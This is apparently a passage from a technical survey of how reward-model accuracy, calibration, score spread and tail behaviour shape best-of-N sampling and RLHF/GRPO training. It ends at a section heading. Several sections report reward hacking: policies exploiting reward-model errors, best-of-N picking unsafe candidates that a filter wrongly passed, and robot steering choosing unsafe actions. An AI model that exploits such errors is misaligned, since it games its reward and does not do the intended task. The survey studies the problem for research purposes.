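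A test of how well models predict the strength of a preference gives better evidence that graded training adds information. The researchers took three reward models that had been trained on the same ratings in simpler ways, froze them, and fitted cutoffs to their scores. On 448 test pairs, these models predicted the exact rating at most 16% of the time, compared with 30% for the model that had learned its scores and cutoffs together. Fitting cutoffs after training did not recover the information about preference strength that the scores lacked.

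*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) computed the expected calibration error of public reward models on RewardBench 2, using the probability each model implied for the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for math and for following precise instructions.

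This is compatible with Shen and colleagues' result because the two comparisons vary different things. Public reward models differ in size, starting model and training data, and *RewardUQ* found that size and starting model mattered most for its own accuracy and calibration scores. A strong starting model can improve both accuracy and calibration. Shen and colleagues changed only the share of wrong labels, and calibration improved while the model got worse. A developer who suspects that new labels are worse than old ones is in Shen and colleagues' situation, so a lower ECE after retraining is not reassuring. Thies and colleagues leave open whether poor calibration harms the language models trained on these rewards.

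## How picking the top-scored response magnifies reward errors

Only the order of the scores affects which response best-of-N sampling picks, so it doesn't use the probabilities that calibration tests check. The quality of its output depends on whether the few highest-scored responses are good, and average pairwise accuracy gives those responses very little weight.

### The top of the ranking decides

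Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this as a formula. Rank all the responses that a policy might give to a prompt by their proxy score. Let u be a response's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average gold reward at that position. The highest-scored of N random responses then has an average gold reward of

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

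At N = 1, the chosen response is equally likely to come from anywhere in the score ranking, but at N = 64, it comes from the top 1% nearly half the time. If a developer compares random pairs of the policy's responses, about 2% of the pairs include a top-1% response, and only one pair in 10,000 includes two.

Suppose ten responses to a prompt have gold rewards from 1 to 10, and two reward models rank them with evenly spaced scores. Both models place the better five above the worse five, but one reverses the order within the worse five and the other reverses the order within the better five. Each gets 10 of the 45 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 78%. The errors are mirror images, so the margins also match, and neither log loss nor calibration error can distinguish the models. The table shows the average gold reward of the response each model scores highest among N of the ten.

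| N | Errors at the bottom | Errors at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

The models tie at N = 2 because best-of-2 is a pairwise comparison. With more candidates, the model with errors at the bottom gets close to choosing perfectly, while the other peaks at N = 3 and then gets worse.

Gui and colleagues proved that V(N) cannot have more turning points than Q(u). If average quality rises with score all the way up the ranking, a larger N never hurts, however noisy the reward model is. They also showed that the result of picking from N responses depends mainly on the top 1/N of the ranking. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% therefore has little effect until N approaches 1,000.

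In a simulation from *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), about one in forty of the candidates that passed a safety filter was actually unsafe, with a true reward of 0.2 instead of 0.8. The reward model was more likely to greatly overestimate the unsafe candidates. Best-of-N selection returned an unsafe response 2.3% of the time at N = 1 and almost always at N = 8,192. Yet only about 5% of random pairs of accepted candidates contain one safe and one unsafe response, so getting every such pair wrong would lower accuracy by at most about five points.

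### Gold reward plus normal noise

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise:

r = r* + z

Here the gold reward r* and the noise z are both normally distributed around zero, with variances σr² and σ². Gao and colleagues show that a response with proxy score c then has an average gold reward of d·c, where

d = σr² / (σr² + σ²)

Picking a response for its high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise that raised the score, in proportion to their variances. Let d be the share of the gain in proxy score that reflects a real gain in quality. Wen and colleagues call d the degree of over-optimization, although a higher value means a better proxy.

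Wen and colleagues also work out the accuracy of such a proxy:

accuracy = 1 − ∫₀^∞ (1/(σr√π)) · e^(−x²/(4σr²)) · Φ(−x/(√2·σ)) dx

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They call the relationship too complex to solve analytically and compute it numerically, but it has a simple closed form.

Take two responses. Their gold rewards differ by √2·σr·X and their noise by √2·σ·Y, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. Suppose the first response is better, so X is positive. The proxy agrees if σr·X + σ·Y is positive, which means Y > −(σr/σ)·X. Now plot X and Y as a point on a plane. All directions from the origin are equally likely, so the probability of agreement is a ratio of angles. Positive X covers an angle of π. Within it, the proxy agrees from −arctan(σr/σ) up to π/2, so

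accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(σr/σ)/π

Because arctan(σr/σ) equals arcsin(√d), this gives

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

d = sin²(π · (accuracy − 1/2))

Since √d is the correlation between proxy and gold reward, this is the same relationship that converts DeBERTa's ranking change rates into correlations.

The integral gives the same answer. With a = σr/σ and φ the standard normal density, substituting t = x/(√2·σr) turns the integral into 2∫₀^∞ φ(t)Φ(−at) dt. The integral is 1/2 at a = 0, and its derivative with respect to a is −1/(π(1 + a²)), so it equals 1/2 − arctan(a)/π for every a. With equal variances, for instance, both versions give an accuracy of exactly 75%.

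The next table applies the formula to best-of-16, with gains in standard deviations of the gold reward. A perfect reward model would gain 1.77.

| Accuracy | Proxy gain | Real gain | Real share, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.18 | 1.43 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 3.00 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| 65% | 3.89 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 5.71 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

When accuracy drops from 70% to 65%, each unit of proxy gain brings about 40% less real gain. A developer who keeps sampling until the proxy reaches a target score would lose that full 40%.

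With N fixed at 16, the loss is smaller. The real gain is proportional to √d, so it falls by 23%, from 1.04 to 0.80. That is close to the 25% loss in accuracy above chance, from 20 points to 15. Restoring the original gain would take about 55 responses per prompt instead of 16. But the proxy gain rises by about 30%, so the worse reward model appears to produce the bigger improvement.

The size of the proxy gain depends on the units assumed for the scores. In this model, noise widens the spread of scores, whereas random label flips compress it. Halving all the scores would double the real gain per unit of proxy gain without changing which responses are chosen. The real gain at a fixed N depends on √d, which has no units. Wen and colleagues normalized the rewards before estimating d. If that gave both rewards the same variance, they measured √d instead of d, which could explain part of the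 mismatch they found with the predicted curve. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) avoids reward units by measuring how often the chosen response would win a comparison. Even by that measure, best-of-N can still exploit errors in the reward model.

The accuracy in the formula is agreement with the gold order on the policy's own responses, which is not quite the accuracy developers usually have. Random errors in held-out labels make a reward model look worse than it is, and easy test pairs make it look better. Suppose a proxy orders 75% of test pairs correctly, but the policy's own responses vary only half as much in quality as the test responses. With the same noise, accuracy on the policy's responses is 65%, and d is 0.20 instead of 0.50.

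### When the gold reward falls

Under independent normal noise, a larger N always raises the gold reward, though more slowly than the proxy reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a 6-billion-parameter gold model, however, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell as optimization continued. Their training labels always favored the response with the higher gold reward, so over-optimization doesn't require corrupted labels.

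They measured optimization by how far it moves the distribution of responses away from the starting policy. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log-ratio in the penalty used for reinforcement learning. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N. With k as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-N: R = k(α − βk)

reinforcement learning: R = k(α − β log k)

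The constant α sets the early rise, and β sets the later decline. The best-of-N curve peaks at k = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size, and larger proxies had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to N = 60,000. The prediction held up, although raising N from 1,000 to 60,000 increases k by only about 30%.

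Gao and colleagues attribute the slower rise of the gold reward to noise of the kind in the normal model, and most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They did not test this interpretation of the curves separately, but it fits the systematic label errors that lead a reward model to favor length. The resulting reward error depends on the response and grows as selection favors longer ones, so it is not independent noise.

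Gao and colleagues found some support for held-out testing, though they call the evidence weak. Reward models with the same validation loss reached roughly similar gold rewards at N = 1,000, regardless of their size and training data. This result also concerns loss rather than accuracy, and both the training and validation labels were clean.

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy did not determine how the gold reward changed as N grew. They trained ten reward models with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model for the others. The gold reward hardly fell when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, even though some proxy-gold pairs had similar accuracy in both cases. The second gold model was itself trained on wrong labels, so the decline doesn't necessarily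 mean that people would have liked the responses less.

The amount of preference data also limits how much optimization is worthwhile. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL divergence from the starting policy and the number of comparisons each cap the possible gain, and the lower cap applies. Once the divergence exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, increasing it further doesn't raise the limit.

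### Heavy tails and uneven noise

The normal model also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose half of a policy's responses are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of 0. The proxy score is the gold reward plus an independent error drawn from one of three distributions, each with a scale of 1. The table shows the probability that a response with a given proxy score is good.

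| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, a response that scores 10 is far more likely to be a good one with an error of 9 than a bad one with an error of 10. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, so the ratio of those two probabilities is the same at every high score, and the benefit of sampling more responses levels off. Student's t distribution has a heavy tail, in which errors of 99 and 100 are about equally likely. A very high score is then evidence of a large error but almost no evidence of quality, so best-of-N eventually does no better than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues proved this pattern for bounded rewards.

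*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning does not rule out such failures. A policy can raise its average proxy reward by about c, for any c, by producing responses that score above some high threshold t in a fraction c/t of cases. If scores have a heavy tail, the starting model already produces such responses often enough that the divergence needed to reach that fraction shrinks toward zero as t grows. The policy can therefore have a very high proxy reward while remaining almost identical to the starting model and no better than it. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the gold reward without limit.

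Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring strings found some, but they were so improbable that using them would have required a great deal of divergence for very little reward. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the researchers say that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

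That dependence can cause a decline even when all the errors are normally distributed. If errors are larger for bad responses than for good ones, bad responses are overrepresented among the most extreme scores. Gui and colleagues simulated this case and found that best-of-N could do worse than random selection. In one simulation where the gold reward started to fall, the proxy still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

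Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze the same effect for questions with right and wrong answers. For small N, the result depends on pairwise accuracy, which is how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. For large N, it depends on whether the scores of correct or incorrect answers have the larger spread.

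Suppose half of the answers are correct. The proxy gives correct answers an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. When it compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, it ranks the correct one higher 87% of the time. Best-of-N picks a correct answer about 87% of the time near N = 25, but only 78% of the time at N = 1,000, and this share falls toward zero as N keeps growing. If both groups instead have a standard deviation of 1.275, pairwise accuracy is still 87%, but best-of-1,000 picks a correct answer more than 99% of the time.

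Yano and colleagues estimate the N at which the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one as

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. For the first proxy this gives about 3,000, far past the peak near 25, so a developer who waited for n* would already have lost much of the benefit.

### Declines in real reward models

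Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, most of them in mathematics and coding. In 71% of the cases in one analysis, correct answers had the higher average score but incorrect answers had the larger spread. If the scores were exactly normal, best-of-N would fail in all of these cases as N grew large enough.

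Within the range tested, increasing N usually did not reduce accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, overall accuracy rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192, but it fell from 16% to 5% on one group of problems. The researchers chose that group because increasing N hurt accuracy on it, so the drop shows that such problems exist but not how common they are.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of responses by score was correct less often than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. Picking the program that Starling 7B scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. With Nemotron-340B, a much larger reward model, the share fell by 7.6 points. With Eurus-RM-7B,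 it rose when picking from two programs and then fell by 5.9 points by 32.

Robot control experiments show more directly how selection finds errors. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, had a policy propose N actions for a simulated robot, scored them with a deliberately inaccurate simulator, and then rescored the winners with the accurate one. In one analysis, they added noise to the predicted positions of objects and let the robot choose only among actions that the inaccurate simulator rated as safe. At the same decision points, the robot made 95 unsafe choices with 5 candidates and 161 with 75, because more candidates gave it more chances to find an unsafe action wrongly rated as safe.

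A larger N still helped on average. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, the robot completed its task safely in 43.8% of runs with one candidate and 47.0% with 75. An accurate simulator raised the latter figure to 49.8%, so the errors removed about half of the possible improvement. Khattar and colleagues found much larger declines on individual tasks, but they chose those tasks because they showed the effect, and each had only ten runs per setting.

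Accuracy can still be useful as a warning despite these results. Gui and colleagues compared two ways of predicting where a limit on N would help: the quality of the top-scored responses and ordinary ranking accuracy. Given a random case where a limit helped and another where it didn't, the predicted risk was higher for the case where it helped 98% of the time using top-response quality and 97% of the time using ranking accuracy. A limit helped in only 9 of 130 cases, too few to establish which method is better. But Gui and colleagues computed ranking accuracy on responses from the same policies and checked correctness automatically. Accuracy is a weaker test when the held-out pairs come from other models or carry the same label errors as the training data.

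## How the spread of rewards affects reinforcement learning

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses their size. Whether smaller margins between scores hurt training depends on why they are smaller. If all the margins shrink by the same factor, a developer can undo the change by rescaling the scores. Rescaling doesn't help if the score differences that reflect real quality shrink while the errors stay the same size.

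### Reward scale and the KL penalty

The ideal policy under the penalized objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The objective itself shows why:

E[r/2] − β·KL = ½ · (E[r] − 2β·KL)

The factor of ½ makes the gradients smaller but doesn't change the optimum. A higher learning rate compensates for the smaller gradients. Adam, the usual optimizer, mostly compensates automatically, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

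Real training runs stop short of the ideal policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, edited a reward model in controlled ways and trained policies with 1.7 billion parameters on each version. In their theory, a small change in the reward shifts any feature of the responses, such as length, by approximately

κ · Cov(feature, change in reward)

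where the covariance is over the policy's responses to the same prompt. The factor κ is 1/β if training reaches the ideal policy. Early in training it is about the learning rate times the number of steps. The covariance, computed before training, gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which the forecasts for the six starting policies agreed.

When they varied β, the early response stayed the same, and the later response leveled off at about half of what 1/β implies. Doubling β therefore changes little early in a run. By the identity above, halving all the rewards should also change little early on, as long as the optimizer compensates for the smaller gradients.

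### What rescaling cannot restore

Random label flips shrink some margins by a larger factor than others, and this unevenness alone can change the ideal policy. Suppose a starting policy is equally likely to produce responses A, B and C. Annotators compare A and B only with C, and they prefer A 90% of the time and B 99.9% of the time. With clean labels and β = 1, the ideal policy produces B 99% of the time. With 30% of the labels flipped, it produces B only 44% of the time. Multiplying the scores by 3.3 restores A's margin over C, but raises B's share only to 62%. Returning B's share to 99% takes a multiplier of about 25, which would also make any error in the scores 25 times as large.

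Errors matter even when the compression is uniform. Suppose that the gold and proxy rewards of a policy's responses to one prompt follow a joint normal distribution, with standard deviations σ_g and σ_r and correlation ρ. Weighting a normal distribution by exp(r/β) moves its mean but doesn't change its width. The ideal policy therefore has

gold gain = ρ·σ_g·σ_r / β

KL = σ_r² / (2β²)

Solving the second equation for σ_r/β and substituting it into the first gives

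gold gain = ρ·σ_g·√(2·KL)

For a given divergence from the starting policy, the gain depends only on how well the proxy correlates with the gold reward, not on the proxy's scale. The table applies this to three reward models, with β = 1 and σ_g = 1.

| | Clean model | Signal and errors both shrunk to 40% | Only the signal shrunk to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread due to real quality | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
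| Spread due to errors | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gold gain | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Gold gain after rescaling to a divergence of 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | 85% | 85% | 71% |

Before rescaling, the two degraded models look equally bad. After rescaling, one is as good as the original, while the other has lost 30% of its value. Accuracy reflects that loss here because it is measured on the policy's own responses. On held-out pairs whose responses differ three times as much in quality, accuracy would fall only from 95% to 87%.

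### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, rescales the rewards automatically. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one, which sets how strongly the update favors that response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

For the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the advantages are 1.43, −0.65, 0.39 and −1.17. Dividing all four scores by 20 gives exactly the same advantages, so uniform shrinkage has no effect. (Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator, which matters only if the scores become tiny.)

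The division also removes the difference between prompts with large gaps in reward and those with negligible ones. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group whose rewards are not all equal. If seven of eight responses tie and the eighth scores higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the lead.

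This division magnifies errors on near-ties. Suppose real quality has a standard deviation of 1 among the responses to one prompt and 0.1 among the responses to another, and errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 for both. Without the division, the second prompt contributes about 5% of the total squared advantage. With it, the second prompt contributes half, and 80% of that contribution is error. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in training image generators, where reward models give similar images nearly identical scores. The paper calls the problem "illusory advantage" and argues that it leads policies to exploit flaws in the reward model.

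The division also weakens the KL penalty on such prompts. Dividing the rewards by a group standard deviation of 0.1 has roughly the same effect as dividing β by 10, so the policy can drift far from its starting point for a trivial difference in reward.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, the division leaves only the sign of the difference. Training then depends on which of the two on-policy responses scores higher, not on the margin. In this case, pairwise accuracy is close to the right measure if the test pairs come from the policy.

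Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares with the original GRPO, only subtracts the group mean. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyzes this choice when answers are graded only as right or wrong. If a share p of answers is right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it doubles the updates when half of the answers are right and multiplies them by 4.6 when 5% are, so very hard and very easy prompts gain weight relative to those of medium difficulty.

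Relative scale still matters under GRPO when a developer adds several rewards together. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO tends to ignore rewards with lower variance. In a translation task, the policy learned to produce readable text whether or not it matched the original. Suppose two unrelated rewards have equal spread, and label flips shrink the spread of one to 40% of its original size. That reward's share of the variance in the sum drops from 50% to 14%, and normalizing the sum doesn't restore that share. MO-GRPO avoids this by normalizing each reward separately.

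### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin and colleagues studied what happens when a reward model barely separates a policy's responses. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to one prompt:

Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])²]

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses. It depends on how large those differences are but not on whether the better response scores higher, which is all that accuracy measures.

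Low reward variance slows policy gradient methods by making the gradient small. Each response contributes the direction that makes it more likely, weighted by how far its reward is from the policy's average, and the gradient is the average of these contributions. If all the probable responses score close to the policy's average, their weights are small, and the expected reward hardly changes when the policy's parameters change. Razin and colleagues call this a flat objective. They also proved that the gradient cannot grow quickly from there, because the higher derivatives are small as well.

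The result is a lower bound on the time it takes for the expected reward to rise by a chosen amount:

time ≥ c · (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The bound holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy. The constant c depends on the chosen amount, the penalty, the length of responses and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. For a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every response, the proof gives an exponent of −1/2. This matches the effect of scaling all rewards down equally. Without a penalty, making rewards a tenth as large cuts their variance to a hundredth and makes plain gradient training ten times slower.

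They prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the gold reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly equal scores. The inaccurate model gives a single excellent response the top score and puts the rest close together in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, the inaccurate model's accuracy could be as low as 0.2%.

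A developer could fix the first of these models by multiplying its scores. A harder case is a reward model that clearly separates only responses the policy almost never produces, so its scores are well spread on a benchmark but nearly constant in training. GRPO would enlarge even those tiny gaps between scores, which is fine if they all rank the responses correctly. But in a real reward model, errors are most likely to determine the ranking when the gaps are tiny.

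The same argument implies that one policy can learn quickly from a reward model while another learns slowly. This happens when the model gives clearly different rewards to the responses the first policy tends to produce, but similar rewards to those of the second.

*MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a policy gradient step is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. But this improvement is in the reward used for training, and errors in that reward also add to the variance, so high variance doesn't guarantee that the policy actually gets better.

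### The experiment on Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward and relabeled the UltraFeedback pairs with it. They then trained five reward models, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy. They built a sixth from the gold reward by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This doesn't change the order of any two responses to the same prompt, so the sixth model's accuracy is still 100%.

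To compare the models fairly, they divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from some prompts' responses all scoring high and others' all scoring low, which doesn't show which response to a prompt is better.

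| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

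The policy improved more slowly when trained with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than with less accurate ones, none of which ordered more than 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the trained reward models increased the gold reward faster than training with the gold reward directly.

After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with that gain, at 0.940. Variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward, partly because the same change in the policy produces a larger proxy gain when the reward model's scores for the policy's responses are more widely spread.

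These correlations rest on six reward models, and the contrast between variance and accuracy comes from the one built to have low variance. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy correlate at 0.999, so nobody could tell from those five which of the two drives the results. The sixth is in effect the gold reward with the signal removed from half of the prompts. Shrinking the scores on every prompt would not have worked, because the normalization would have undone it. The experiment shows that accuracy can miss a severe loss of signal, but label flips wouldn't normally remove the signal from half of the prompts and leave the rest perfect.

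In repetitions with the smaller Pythia-1B, variance alone was a weaker predictor.

| Setting | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
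| Pythia-1B, scores divided by their typical spread within a prompt | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

The last row is the closest to a test of separation without scale. Once all the reward models had the same average variance during training, on-policy accuracy predicted the gold gain better than the original variances did.

Tests with four public reward models support the same conclusion. With Pythia-1B as the starting policy, GRM-Gemma-2-2B, the reward model with the lowest variance, raised the gold reward most, by 0.176. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and raised the gold reward least, by 0.108, although its own score rose more than any other reward model's. It also had the lowest on-policy accuracy, 64% compared with about 70% for the other three. The order of these two models was the same with GRPO. With other starting policies, different reward models raised the gold reward most.

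Training was also short, at most six epochs. In longer runs with a less accurate model, the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. More accurate models reached a given gold reward with less divergence from the starting policy, as the formula with ρ and KL predicts. Run length also mattered in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their covariance forecasts ranked reward model edits well by the change in gold reward over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but by step 200 the ranking of their artificial edits had reversed.

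### Raising the variance on purpose

Multiplying the rewards increases their variance, but it may not fix the slow training associated with low variance. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, it didn't change the trends. They suspect that when the variance is low, noise from sampling a few responses can dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplying the rewards amplifies that noise too.

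*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that changes the spacing of the scores instead. For each group of responses, the method finds the highest-variance scores that keep the same order, average and allowed range. The solution always moves the top responses to the maximum and the bottom ones to the minimum, with at most one value in between. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 1, 0.7, 0 and 0, and the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.19. Yang and colleagues report faster training with GRPO. For a reward model trained on wrong labels, though, the method keeps every mistake in the ranking and may enlarge it. In this example, the gap between the second and third responses grows from 0.2 to 0.7, whether or not their order is right.

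*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards and reports steadier gradients on math problems. The noise increases the variance of the rewards, which lowers the bound on training time. But the noise contains no information about which answer is better, so higher variance is not evidence of a better reward model.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Variance at the start of training can also mislead because it changes as the policy changes. Shang and colleagues followed the whole course of training for a simplified policy, to find out which responses gain probability. In the simplest version, each response has its own logit, a number that determines its probability, and the logit changes at the rate

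π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

A response that the policy already produces often therefore moves faster than a better one that it rarely produces.

This can make a policy stall at a mediocre response. With their rewards of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others, suppose the policy produces the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 50% of the time, and each of 49 bad ones 1% of the time. The average reward is −0.08. The mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.44 and the best one's at 0.011, so the best response becomes less likely even though it has the highest reward. As the mediocre response takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8, the reward variance falls toward zero and training nearly stops.

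If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward is −0.98 and only the best response's logit grows. Training then leads straight to the best response, even though the reward variance at the start is 0.04, about a twentieth of the 0.81 under the correct rewards.

Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effects on this process.

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
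| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to produce it |
| A bad but probable response gets a mediocre score | Harmful: the policy can stall there |
| A response other than the best gets a wrong score below the policy's average | Usually benign: it doesn't gain probability |
| A very improbable response gets a wrong score | Benign: it barely affects the updates |
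| A mediocre but probable response gets a low score | Beneficial if it prevents a stall |

The result for improbable responses holds only for a limited training time, and longer runs require the responses to be more improbable. A rare response with a very high score can still affect training eventually.

The effect of giving mediocre responses low scores also depends on how similar they are to the best response. In a neural network, making one response more likely makes similar ones more likely too. Shang and colleagues proved that if a mediocre response closely resembles the best one, training may have to reward the mediocre response to reach the best one.

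They also found stalls in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for following just one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for following both could lead it to learn both.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues used their categories to define harm-aware accuracy, which excuses some of these errors. For examples with one preferred response y⁺ and one or more rejected responses y⁻, it is the share of examples in which

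max r(y⁻) < max{ r(y⁺), V̄ }

where the left side is the highest score of any rejected response, and V̄ is the average score of the policy's own responses to the same prompt. Without V̄, this is ordinary accuracy. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts an error. If the policy's responses average 0.6, harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would make neither response more likely. If they average 0.3, the error counts.

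The measure requires sampling from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training it. The measure predicts the results of training somewhat better than ordinary accuracy in most of the tests.

Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than ordinary accuracy. If all scores were random draws from the same symmetric distribution, a test with one rejected response would give 62.5% rather than the 50% usually expected from guessing. The measure can also be too lenient if the test responses come from a much weaker model than the policy. They may then all score below V̄, and the reward model would get 100% however it ranked them.

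### Do label flips lower reward variance?

No published study appears to have measured how label flips affect reward variance after normalization. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the responses and kept the labels correct. Afsharrad and colleagues randomized preference ratings but reported benchmark accuracy, not how widely the scores spread over a policy's own responses. In an experiment on HH-RLHF, Wu measured the mean margin on held-out pairs. The mean margin drops both when scores shrink and when more pairs are ranked in the wrong order, so the variance can't be inferred from it.

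Theory doesn't settle the direction either. Suppose 60% of a clean model's variance lies between responses to the same prompt, and flips shrink those differences to 40% of their size. If the differences between prompts stay the same, the within-prompt share of variance drops to 19%. If they shrink in proportion, it stays at 60%. Preference labels don't determine which happens, because they don't constrain how scores compare across prompts. Errors the model learns from wrong labels could raise the share again. So could a growing reliance on length, which Wu observed, since responses to one prompt often differ in length.

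The likely loss of gold reward also depends on the training method. At a flip rate of 16.3%, Wu's DeBERTa models had lost half of their mean margin. Their ranking changes suggest that they had lost only about a tenth of their correlation with the clean model. If the same held for a policy's own responses, the predicted gain in gold reward would be about half as large for the ideal policy under a fixed β, but only about a tenth smaller if a developer rescaled the scores to reach the original divergence.

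## How well accuracy and benchmarks predict trained policies

To test how useful held-out accuracy is, researchers optimize a policy against each of several reward models and check whether the more accurate reward models produce better policies. The reported correlations between accuracy and policy quality range from below zero to 0.87. Much of the disagreement comes from which reward models the researchers compared and how they optimized the policies. Accuracy distinguishes badly damaged reward models from sound ones fairly well, but it is much less useful for choosing among sound ones, especially for reinforcement learning.

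### Ten reward models with different flip rates

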